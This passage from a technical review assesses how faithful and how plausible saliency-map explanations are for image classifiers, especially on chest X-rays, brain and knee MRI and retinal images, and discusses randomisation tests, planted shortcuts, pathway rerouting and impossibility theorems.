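Binder and colleagues also point out that scrambling from the top leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If these layers don't respond to a region of the image, no later layer can use it, whether its weights are trained or random. A faithful map should therefore give the region a low value both before and after scrambling. When the researchers scrambled the later layers of a VGG-16, regions such as a lake and a lawn stayed unimportant in the LRP maps. In a ResNet, connections that skip layers carry information past a scrambled layer, so the class scores can change little, in which case a faithful map should also change little.

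This objection matters most for shortened versions of the test. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) scrambles only the last layer and the last block of its two chest X-ray networks. *Unifying VXAI*, a 2025 review, lists alternatives such as scrambling the early layers first or averaging the comparison over several noisy copies of the image.

Binder and colleagues report that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the gradient-based methods on the randomisation test, but clearly better on a test that replaces image regions with blurred copies and tracks the class score. They take this as a reason to distrust the randomisation ranking. However, in Tomsett and colleagues' study, an edge detector also did well on a test of this kind, so a high score there doesn't show that Guided Backpropagation is faithful.

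### Recent results across networks and types of image

Studies from 2026 confirm that the result depends on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a transformer for medical images that produces its own map along with its prediction. After the researchers scrambled all its weights, the map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which alone would suggest almost no change. But the patch rankings in the two maps were negatively correlated, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, about what chance would give.

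Cosine similarity is misleading here because all the values in a smooth map are positive and close together. If three patches have values 5, 5 and 6 before scrambling and 6, 5 and 5 afterwards, the cosine similarity is 85/86 ≈ 0.99, although the most important patch is now among the least important. RISE also had a cosine similarity near 1 in this study, probably because it gives even irrelevant regions large values.

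*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), however, scrambled the last three layers of a VGG16 and found that only SSIM detected a change for one family of maps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of the problems that Binder and colleagues described. If a study reports only one similarity measure, the same method can therefore pass or fail depending on which measure it is.

Other measures of quality also depend on the network and the type of image. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared 11 saliency methods on three networks, using ordinary photographs and ten medical datasets. They did not run a randomisation test. They ranked the methods on six measures, including insertion, deletion and stability under small changes to the image, and averaged the ranks, with lower values being better:

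| Method and network | Photographs | CT scans | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grad-CAM**, ResNet-50 | 2.67 | 7.78 | 5.50 |
| **Grad-CAM**, vision transformer | 2.17 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| **Guided Backpropagation**, ResNet-50 | 4.50 | 5.39 | 4.17 |
| **Guided Backpropagation**, vision transformer | 6.67 | 4.33 | 3.83 |

On the ResNet-50, Grad-CAM was the best method for photographs and the worst for CT scans. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original randomisation tests, was the best for skin images on both networks in the table. SmoothGrad came first overall on the ResNet-50 and eleventh on the vision transformer. The study included only images that the network had classified correctly, so it did not test maps for wrong diagnoses.

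### Planting a feature

Because the regions a classifier relies on are usually unknown, researchers can build images in which only one region could help it. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) draws a filled or empty circle, square or triangle onto busy scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The scene carries no information about the shape, so a map that marks the scene is probably wrong. Some shapes are very small, which makes the test hard for methods that produce coarse maps.

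A more clinical benchmark plants a shortcut in real X-rays. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used hand X-rays, which a network sorts into five age groups by the appearance of the bones. They added a hospital tag, "MGH", to the training images of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network on the altered set. In other versions, the shortcut was a striped pattern or a blurred background. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

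A network might ignore the tag, so they measured its influence directly. They took images without the tag that the network had not assigned to the pre-puberty group, added the tag, and counted how often the network then chose that group:

spurious score = share of these images that switch to the shortcut's class when the shortcut is added

If 180 of 200 X-rays switch, the score is 0.9. A network that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the shortcut, and one counted as normal only if it scored below 0.1 for every shortcut and class.

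With networks of both kinds, the researchers could make three comparisons:

| What it tests | Maps compared | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding a known shortcut** | Shortcut network on a tagged X-ray, against a map that marks only the tag | Similar |
| **Raising suspicion of an unknown shortcut** | Shortcut network and normal network, both on an X-ray without the tag | Different |
| **Avoiding false alarms** | Shortcut network and normal network, both on a tagged X-ray | Different |

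The researchers measured similarity with SSIM, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. Two unrelated natural images typically score below 0.005.

They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. When the X-ray contained the tag or the stripes, the maps could reveal that the network relied on them. The maps were less effective for the blurred background. They also marked shortcuts for normal networks that did not use them. A developer who trusted such a map might spend weeks trying to remove a shortcut that the classifier had never learned.

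### Why the planted feature may not be the right answer

A network can solve a planted task without using the whole planted feature. For example, it may need only one corner to recognise a triangle in a *Where's Waldo?* scene. A faithful map would then mark only that corner and score lower because the answer key includes the whole triangle.

The spurious score has a similar limitation. A score of 0.9 shows that adding the tag is usually enough to change the network's answer, but the network may still use the bones when a child's X-ray contains both the tag and immature bones. If it uses both, a map that marks both is faithful but is marked down because the answer key includes only the tag.

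*ShapBPT* (2026) removes this doubt by replacing the network with a formula. The "classifier" returns the share of an object's pixels that are visible:

ν(S) = |S ∩ G| / |G|

where S is the set of visible pixels and G is the set of pixels that belong to the object. If the object has 400 pixels and 100 are visible, the score is 0.25. Every object pixel contributes 1/400 and every other pixel contributes 0, so the correct map is certain. The study used 574 photographs to compare ways of estimating Shapley values for regions of an image. But this test cannot include Grad-CAM, which needs a network's feature maps, and a method that works on such a simple formula may still fail on a deep network.

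A planted feature may also be easier to find than a real one. *Feature salience* (2026) tested maps on watermarked images and concludes that the maps follow a feature's visual prominence rather than how informative it is for the task. A benchmark that plants a bright tag could therefore overstate how well maps find a faint shortcut.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A developer who already suspects a tag can cover it and see whether the model's score changes. Maps would be more valuable if they revealed shortcuts that nobody had suspected. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this case using X-rays without the tag, and none of the methods could conclusively distinguish the shortcut network from the normal one.

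The map may still be faithful, because an X-ray with no tag may contain no tag-related evidence to mark. The developer would have to look at the right X-ray, request a map for the right class and recognise the highlighted tag as a problem.

The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend using it. The researchers told only some of them about possible shortcuts. Among the rest, no type of explanation was effective for detecting that the classifier relied on a shortcut.

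SmoothGrad maps did not help even the participants who knew about possible shortcuts. Of the explanations, only TCAV helped them, and only with visible shortcuts. TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept the user defines, so it can test for a shortcut such as a hospital tag only if someone thinks of it in advance.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It scores explanations differently and argues that some may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. But a statistical difference between two sets of maps helps developers only if they can see it, and developers usually have no shortcut-free network for comparison.

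Combining many maps may help reveal shortcuts. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into named segments and tabulates how much importance the maps assign to each kind of segment. In its tests, the tables revealed shortcuts even when few of the images contained them. For the hospital, such a table might show that the "corner text" segment received a large share of the importance in one class. This requires software that recognises corner text as a segment, and such software is less likely to recognise a blurred background or an unusual exposure.

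### Pathway rerouting

An insertion test restores pixels in the order the saliency map ranks them and tracks the class score, but it does not measure how the network arrives at that score. For example, a network that recognises pneumonia through units that respond to haze might give a partly masked X-ray the same score through units that respond to the jagged edges of the mask. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) calls this pathway rerouting.

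To see how high the insertion score can go, Zhang and McMillan wrote a method that optimises a map directly for it, called Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO). EQO searches for five masks that keep 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the image visible, with each mask contained in the next larger one. It uses gradients to adjust each mask to raise the class score, then averages the five masks to produce the saliency map.

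EQO had the highest insertion score in every setting Zhang and McMillan tested. With a VGG16 on ImageNet photographs, it scored 0.729, compared with 0.487 for the best existing method. But its maps were scattered fragments, and when they deleted the top-ranked pixels instead of inserting them, the class score fell more slowly than with any of the existing methods.

They then measured how much of the insertion score depended on the part of the network that had produced the original prediction:

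1. Run the network on the unmasked image.
2. In the last block of feature maps, switch off the channel whose loss lowers the class probability most. Repeat until the probability has fallen to half its original value or less.
3. Run the insertion test again with these channels switched off throughout.
4. Compute ρ = (insertion score with these channels off) / (insertion score with all channels on).

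If ρ is 0.4, the map keeps 40% of its insertion score. A value near 1 means the map barely depends on the channels behind the original prediction. EQO had a ρ of 0.793 on the VGG16 and 0.822 on a ResNet-50. The other methods in the main comparison, including Zhang and McMillan's corrected versions of EQO, had values of 0.36 to 0.46. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels left almost every score intact (ρ close to 0.995), so the drop comes from which channels are missing, not how many.

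The black-image test checks whether EQO's search can create a prediction from an image that contains no objects. EQO received a completely black image and had to produce a map for each class in turn, except the class that the network already predicted for black. The mask blends the black image with a second plain colour, so it can draw patterns of its own. These patterns alone led five of the six networks to predict the requested class in at least 94% of the trials, and the sixth to do so in 92.8%.

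Their remedy, ClipGrad, restricts the search. At each step, the software computes how the activations inside the network should change to raise the score. ClipGrad blocks any change that would move an activation further from its value for the original image. If a unit had an activation of 2 for the original and has 3 for the masked image, the search may lower it to 2.9 but may not raise it to 3.1. A looser version only prevents the search from activating units that were silent for the original image. The table shows the results for the VGG16:

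| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ρ | Black image produces requested class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EQO** | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 94.7% |
| **EQO with strict ClipGrad** | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 | 0.1% |
| **EQO with looser ClipGrad** | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.423 | 0.1% |
| **Grad-CAM** | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 | – |
| **RISE** | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 | – |

Two versions of ClipGrad have a much smaller lead than EQO on insertion, but both still score higher than Grad-CAM and RISE. Zhang and McMillan recommend pairing an insertion score with ρ or the black-image test. These two checks can disagree, as with a third version of ClipGrad that had an unremarkable ρ of 0.424 on the VGG16 but produced the requested class from a black image 95.2% of the time.

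Both Schinagl and colleagues and Møller and colleagues train explainers on deletion and insertion scores. Zhang and McMillan did not test these explainers, but EQO shows that a method can get excellent scores by exploiting the network's response to masks.

However, ρ is a rough measure, because setting channels to zero may put the network in a state that no real image produces. Zhang and McMillan use ρ only to compare methods and set no threshold above which a map counts as unfaithful. On a vision transformer, where they masked patch tokens instead of channels, EQO's ratio was 0.453, slightly better than the 0.462 and 0.467 of two established methods. The black-image test still flagged EQO on that model. All the experiments used everyday photographs. Replacements that look more like real images might allow less rerouting.

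### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

Better tests cannot remove every limit, because some questions have no reliable answer in the map. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this for a large group of methods in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** As before, the values in the map add up to the score difference between the image and the reference.
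- **Linearity.** If the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the value that it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have both properties. The question is how the score changes when one feature varies within a certain distance of its current value, such as whether the pneumonia score changes if the hospital's marker becomes slightly brighter or darker.

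The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and that its value in the reference (or in at least one reference, if there are several) lies outside the range in question, as it usually does when the reference is black. The second is that the classifier comes from a family of models flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near the image with linear behaviour elsewhere, as reasonably large ReLU networks are.

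Now take any rule that looks only at the map's value for the marker and decides whether the score responds to it. Its specificity is the probability that it correctly clears a classifier that does not respond, and its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly catches one that does. Both refer to the worst case among all the models the family allows. Under the assumptions, for any complete and linear method,

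specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each. A rule that detects at least 90% of responsive classifiers in the worst case has a worst-case specificity of at most 0.1.

The proof constructs classifiers that behave differently near the image but get the same map. A single pixel is enough to show how. Suppose its brightness is 0.5, the reference is 0, and the question is what happens between 0.4 and 0.6:

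| Classifier | Score at 0 | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Value in map | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flat** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Rising** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 4 |
| **Falling** | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −4 |

Because the image has only one pixel, completeness requires that pixel's attribution to be 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for all three classifiers. This attribution correctly measures how much higher the score is than it would be if the pixel were black, but it doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

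The plain gradient does distinguish the three, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can be used to answer such questions reliably when the changes are small enough. It has no such guarantee for larger changes.

Because the theorem concerns the worst case, maps could still work well for the networks that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether the maps revealed the direction and strength of the response. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing, as did the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME on images. However, each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, so these experiments are weaker evidence about whole markers or lesions, which a developer would normally ask about. The theorem itself, however, extends to groups of features.

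*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of features that carry the same information can be both faithful and stable. In the invented hospital, suppose the marker and the printed label always appear together. One training run may produce a classifier that uses the marker, and the next an equally accurate one that uses the label. A ranking that stays the same across both runs is therefore unfaithful to one of the classifiers. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that ordinary maps can fail even for very simple functions of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features together.

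Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the classifier many times to answer it. To test the marker's effect, a developer could change its brightness, move it or remove it on hundreds of X-rays and record the classifier's scores.

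## Testing plausibility against human annotations

Plausibility is easier to test than faithfulness. The tester needs only the saliency maps and a human record of where the evidence is, such as a radiologist's outline of an abnormality, and doesn't have to run the classifier. This probably helps explain why the test is popular. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites a study in which 32% of 25 machine-learning practitioners chose an explanation method by its plausibility.

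### Measures of agreement

Suppose a chest X-ray is divided into 20 equal cells, and a radiologist outlines a hazy patch that covers four of them. A saliency map gives these four cells the values 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Of the other 16 cells, one has 0.7, one has 0.5, six have 0.1 and eight have 0.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares the set of highlighted cells H with the set of outlined cells L:

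IoU = |H ∩ L| / |H ∪ L|

The map has graded values, so the tester must first decide how high a value counts as highlighted. The result depends heavily on this threshold:

| Threshold | Highlighted cells inside the outline | Highlighted cells outside it | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| **0.55** | 3 | 1 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| **0.45** | 3 | 2 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| **0.25** | 4 | 2 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
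| **0.05** | 4 | 8 | 4/12 = 0.33 |

Many studies set the threshold with Otsu's method, which splits the values into a high and a low group to maximize the variance between the groups. Here it puts the top five cells in the high group, which gives an IoU of 0.50.

The pointing game needs no threshold because it uses only the map's highest-valued pixel. An image counts as a hit if that pixel lies inside the outline, and the hit rate is the share of images that are hits. The example map scores a hit, but it would still score one if the other 19 cells all had a value of 0.99.

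A third measure is the share of the map's total value that falls inside the outline:

share = (sum of Mᵢ inside the outline) / (sum of all Mᵢ) = 2.7 / 4.5 = 0.60

A map with the same value everywhere would get 0.20, because the outline covers a fifth of the image. Larger abnormalities therefore give higher shares by chance. The share also doesn't measure how much of the outlined area the map misses. A map that marked one outlined cell and nothing else would have a perfect share of 1 but an IoU of 0.25.

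The human record can also come from an eye tracker. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, used recordings of people looking at 144 photographs. They blurred the points where people's eyes rested, with a blur about one degree of visual angle wide, to get an attention map for each photograph. A tester can then correlate the saliency map M with the attention map G:

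r = Σ(Mᵢ − M̄)(Gᵢ − Ḡ) / √[Σ(Mᵢ − M̄)² × Σ(Gᵢ − Ḡ)²]

where M̄ and Ḡ are the averages of the two maps. If the radiologist looks equally long at the four outlined cells and nowhere else, r is 0.73. If they also spend as long on two cells of the other lung, where the saliency map is 0, to compare the two sides, r falls to 0.48. The saliency map and the disease are the same in both cases. The viewer's task matters too. In the recordings that Liu and colleagues used, people either named the object in a photograph or explained why a given label fitted it, which gives two attention maps for the same image.

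### Seven methods on chest X-rays

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. The test set had 668 X-rays from 500 patients, and the comparison covered ten findings, including an enlarged heart, lung lesions and support devices such as pacemakers and tubes. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others, who knew which findings each X-ray contained, drew their own outlines and marked the most representative point of each finding.

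The agreement of these three radiologists with the reference sets a realistic standard, because radiologists use some discretion in drawing boundaries. Even for an enlarged heart, the finding with the best overlap, the three radiologists' IoU was only 0.72.

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121, a common convolutional network, generally located the findings better than the other combinations of method and network. It still did worse than the radiologists:

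| Grad-CAM compared with the radiologists | IoU | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| **Average over ten findings** | 24.0% lower | 29.4% lower |
| **Lung lesions** | 76.2% lower | 65.9% lower |
| **Findings with a significantly lower score** | 5 | 7 |
| **Findings with a significantly higher score** | 2 | 0 |

The maps were worst for small findings and for those with long or irregular shapes, so they would be least reliable for the findings that a doctor is most likely to overlook. They often extended past anatomical boundaries, and when an X-ray contained several separate abnormalities, they tended to cover them all with one large blob. Saporta and colleagues suspect that these problems are partly due to Grad-CAM's coarse grid, which the software stretches to the size of the X-ray.

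A more accurate classifier did not always have more plausible maps. For support devices, the classifier's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.969, but its maps had an IoU of only 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.355. The AUC is the probability that a random image with the finding gets a higher score than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Overlap tended to be higher when the classifier was more confident, but the rank correlation over all findings was weak, at 0.285.

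### Sixteen methods on brain and knee MRI

A brain MRI examination usually includes several types of scan, each showing different tissue properties. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh studied a network that tells low-grade from high-grade gliomas, a kind of brain tumour, using four types of scan: T1, T1 with a contrast agent, T2 and FLAIR. One neurosurgeon told them that 90% of the time spent reading such images goes on the contrast scan. A map that highlights the tumour only on the other scans would therefore miss what this doctor cares about most.

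To capture this, Jin and colleagues calculated the share inside the tumour outline separately for each scan type m and weighted it by φₘ, the importance of that scan type to the classifier:

weighted share = Σₘ (φₘ × shareₘ) / Σₘ φₘ

They set φₘ to a Shapley value, which they obtained by zeroing the tumour region in different combinations of scans and measuring the classifier's accuracy. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for the contrast scan, 0.3 for FLAIR, 0.1 for T1 and 0 for T2:

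| | Contrast | FLAIR | T1 | T2 | Plain average | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Map A** | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| **Map B** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The weights come from the classifier and the outline from a human, so the measure mixes faithfulness with plausibility. It also doesn't capture how a map divides importance between scans, because each share is relative to the total for its own scan. A map could put 99% of its importance on the irrelevant T2 scan and still score 1 if the rest lay inside the tumour on the other three. Jin and colleagues use a separate measure to check whether ranking the scan types by the map's totals gives the same order as ranking them by their importance to the classifier.

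They tested 16 saliency methods and asked six neurosurgeons how closely the maps matched their clinical judgement. The table shows five of the methods, with ratings on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Share inside tumour | Weighted share | IoU | Neurosurgeons' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradient times input** | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| **Guided Grad-CAM** | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| **Integrated Gradients** | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
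| **SmoothGrad** | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| **Grad-CAM** | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.0 |

Grad-CAM, the best method on chest X-rays, was the worst here. It can produce only one map for all four scans. No method had an IoU above 0.08.

The neurosurgeons gave SmoothGrad the highest rating, although most of its saliency lay outside the tumour. Across the rated maps, the ratings correlated at 0.43 with both versions of the share and at 0.26 with IoU. The neurosurgeons also agreed poorly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16, where 1 means perfect agreement), so a map's plausibility may depend a good deal on which doctor rates it.

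*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger study, which involved 30 neurosurgeons and added a classifier that detects torn cartilage on knee MRI. The ratings correlated at 0.59 with the weighted share, and alpha rose to 0.528, still below the usual cut-off of 0.667.

This study also tested whether a map looks less plausible when the classifier is wrong, as it should if doctors are to use maps to catch errors. For occlusion on the brain scans, the median weighted share was 0.55 for right predictions and 0.24 for wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped so much that a doctor could not have told from a single map whether the prediction was right. For SmoothGrad, both medians were 0.39. On the knee scans, no method gave significantly more plausible maps for right predictions. The knee maps had already failed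 a deletion test, in which removing the marked regions harmed the classifier no more than removing random ones, so they could hardly have revealed its errors.

Researchers have studied other kinds of medical image less. Jin, Li and Hamarneh mention a 2020 study in which Singh and colleagues compared 13 methods on a classifier of eye diseases by asking 14 clinicians to rate the clinical relevance of the maps of retinal images. Ratings save the work of drawing outlines, but the poor agreement among the neurosurgeons suggests that such a study needs many raters. Jin, Li and Hamarneh also mention a study by de Souza and colleagues of five gradient-based methods on endoscopic images of early cancer, in which the plain gradient matched the doctors' outlines best. No method has been the most plausible on every kind of image.

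### Classifiers that work without the relevant anatomy

A low plausibility score has several possible causes. As Saporta and colleagues point out, the classifier may use the right region while the map fails to show it, the map may correctly show that the classifier uses the wrong region, or both the classifier and the map may be wrong. The score can't distinguish between these cases. Saporta and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on saliency maps to judge whether a classifier uses the right region.

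The reference outline may also leave out real evidence. For support devices, the radiologists were told to ignore heart monitor wires and skin stickers. A classifier could well use these, since patients with tubes often have monitors too, and a map that faithfully highlighted them would then get a low score.

Masking the anatomy gives more direct evidence of a shortcut. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish dataset, PadChest, and five conditions. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on five versions of the images:

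- the full X-ray
- the X-ray with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the X-ray with a box around the lungs blacked out
- only the lungs
- only the box around the lungs

Removing the box removes the shape of the lungs and most of the chest. Networks trained and tested on what was left of the X-rays still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. Age, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam do not explain this, because simple models that used only these three variables did worse, with an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia.

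These results show that the rest of the image contains information about the diagnosis, but not that an ordinary classifier uses it. Sourget and colleagues therefore also tested the networks trained on full X-rays. For all five conditions, these networks did better on X-rays without the lungs than on X-rays with only the lungs. A radiology resident who looked at the images without the lungs identified only 2 of the 35 conditions that were present.

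Some of this evidence may be medically relevant rather than a shortcut. The heart stays visible when only the lungs are blacked out, and fluid around the lungs may lie just outside their outline. But for pneumonia, the AUC stayed above chance until the mask covered the whole image. The networks also did much worse on X-rays from another dataset, where those trained on images without the lungs were close to chance. One would expect this if they had learned features specific to PadChest.

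Sourget and colleagues then made SHAP maps of some X-rays. One map for an enlarged heart highlighted both the heart and a pacemaker. Pacemakers are more common in patients with enlarged hearts but don't cause the enlargement, so the classifier seems to have combined real evidence with a shortcut. When the lungs were missing from the image, the maps highlighted places at its edge where nothing relevant was visible. A doctor would probably dismiss such a map as noise, although it may correctly show what the classifier used.

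Researchers have found other natural shortcuts. Sourget and colleagues cite studies in which chest drains influenced the detection of collapsed lungs. A drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so a classifier that relies on it recognises patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. Sourget and colleagues also cite work by Haynes and colleagues in which COVID-19 classifiers could still tell healthy from unhealthy X-rays even when the lungs had been removed from the images.

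The eye classifiers gave a different result. Sourget and colleagues trained these networks to detect glaucoma on 1,345 retinal photographs from the Chákṣu dataset. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and especially from the size of its central hollow, the cup, relative to the whole disc.

| Training and test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| **Full photograph** | 0.68 |
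| **Only the disc** | 0.78 |
| **Without the disc** | 0.58 |
| **Without a box around the disc** | 0.44 |

These networks needed the optic disc to detect glaucoma, as a doctor would. Sourget and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hemelings and colleagues in which glaucoma classifiers still did well without the disc, so the result seems to depend on the data or the network.

The networks could still have used the wrong property of the disc. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, but when Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible disc region in the glaucoma images only, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0. The network had evidently learned to treat a larger region as a sign of disease. Its saliency map could match the doctor's outline perfectly without revealing this fault, because the map shows which region affects the output but not which property of that region matters.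 Disc size differs between populations, so the fault could lead to more errors in groups that are rare in the training data.

### Training that makes maps look better

Developers can make maps more plausible by changing how they train the classifier. In adversarial training, the software alters each training image by a tiny amount δ, chosen to mislead the network as much as possible, and then teaches the network to classify the altered image correctly:

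minimise the average of max L(I + δ), where no pixel changes by more than ε

Here L is the network's error. The resulting networks are harder to fool, and their gradient maps usually have less speckle. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared such networks with ordinary ones and with a third kind, which also slightly blurs its feature maps in an early layer. In the study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision saw gradient maps from all three and rated from 1 to 5 whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. The faithfulness figures come from ROAD, the test that fills removed pixels from their neighbours, and higher is better.

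| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rating for information** | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| **Rating for trust** | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| **Faithfulness of gradient maps, small photographs** | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| **Faithfulness of gradient maps, clothing images** | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| **Faithfulness of Integrated Gradients, clothing images** | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
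| **Accuracy, small photographs** | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| **Accuracy, clothing images** | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |

The ratings rose by about a point, while faithfulness improved a little in some tests and fell in others. On a third dataset, of larger photographs, adversarial training improved Integrated Gradients from 0.33 to 0.40, but the gradient maps stayed at 0.13 until the researchers added the blurring. Adversarial training also made the maps less stable in one respect, since they could change noticeably even when the class scores hardly changed.

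The students thus reported more trust in the decisions of networks that were about ten percentage points less accurate. They rated individual images without knowing the networks' accuracy, so the result is weak evidence of how they would choose a classifier. But it suggests that a cleaner map can raise trust even when the classifier is no better. Retraining also produces a new classifier, so the maps don't explain the one a hospital already has.

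Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, included medical images. Their robust networks had training on noisy images or used probability distributions instead of fixed weights, so the results may not carry over to adversarial training. They tested six saliency methods on everyday photographs and on images of colon tissue, skin and blood cells. Their test leaves all pixels in place and repeatedly adds a faint copy of the map to the image:

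new image = old image + 0.1 × map

Nielsen and colleagues count a map as faithful if accuracy falls quickly. Robust networks are known for more plausible maps, but their maps were not consistently more faithful across methods and datasets. The exception was the network with probability distributions, which did best with the plain gradient. This test favours the plain gradient almost by definition, because the gradient is the direction in which a small change to the image affects the output most.

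Liu and colleagues changed the saliency method instead of the classifier. They trained a version of Grad-CAM to combine the network's feature maps and gradients into maps that resembled human attention maps. For image classifiers, this made the maps more plausible but less faithful. For detectors that find vehicles in street scenes, it improved both plausibility and faithfulness. The existing gradient-based maps for these detectors were so poor that human attention maps generally scored higher on deletion and insertion, even though they contain no information about the detector. Guidance from human attention probably helped because people and detectors both rely on the vehicles themselves. With a classifier that relies on a hospital's marker in the corner of the image, the same guidance would make the map less faithful by shifting it away from the marker and towards the lungs.

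### Should plausibility be a goal?

Several frameworks for evaluating explanations treat plausibility as essential. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls it a necessary condition for every purpose of an explanation. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation is useful only if people understand it, and that they can make sense of it only if it is plausible. *Unifying VXAI* includes plausibility among its criteria because it helps people accept and interpret explanations.

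*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* disputes the link between plausibility and understanding. In its example, a classifier that tells bees from flies produces a heatmap that highlights a flower. The heatmap is baffling on its own, but a line of text naming the flower as the reason makes the classifier's reasoning clear, even though no expert would accept that reasoning. Similarly, the corner map for the invented hospital would make sense to a doctor if it were captioned "hospital marker". Adding information may therefore be a better remedy for a baffling map than making the map look more familiar.

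The paper also compares explanation methods to instruments such as microscopes and MRI scanners, which show people what they could not otherwise see. A hospital would not choose a scanner because its images matched what the doctors expected to find.

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) takes a middle position and considers both faithfulness and plausibility desirable.

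The best argument for plausibility is that a doctor in a clinic can check only whether the map fits their medical knowledge. They have the image, the score and the map, but they cannot scramble the network's weights or run a deletion test. In the interviews by Jin, Li and Hamarneh, doctors tended to assume that the map was faithful and to accept or reject the classifier's suggestion based on how reasonable the map looked.

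The guidelines by Jin, Li and colleagues accept this habit and set a different goal for developers, which they call informative plausibility. Maps should look right when the classifier is right and wrong when it is wrong, and faithfulness has to come first. How large the difference must be depends on how good the doctor and the classifier are. Let h be the doctor's accuracy and a the classifier's, and suppose the doctor is equally accurate on every case in which they reject the classifier's answer. Together they beat a more accurate classifier only if

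(share of wrong answers rejected) / (share of right answers rejected) > a(1 − h) / [h(1 − a)]

For a doctor who is right 80% of the time and a classifier that is right 90% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 0.18/0.08 = 2.25. A doctor who rejects 40% of the classifier's right answers would have to reject more than 90% of its wrong ones. The overlapping scores on the brain scans and the lack of difference on the knee scans suggest that current maps are far from making that possible.

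If doctors are to judge maps by what they know, the maps should therefore not be tuned to match what doctors expect, because tuned maps look right even when the classifier is wrong. Human outlines are better used to report plausibility separately for right and wrong predictions. Even a large difference between the two would not prove that the maps are faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted punctuation marks shows. Maps with such a difference would warn the doctor of a possible error, but a confidence score could do the same without appearing to explain the prediction.

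## What clinicians say about saliency maps

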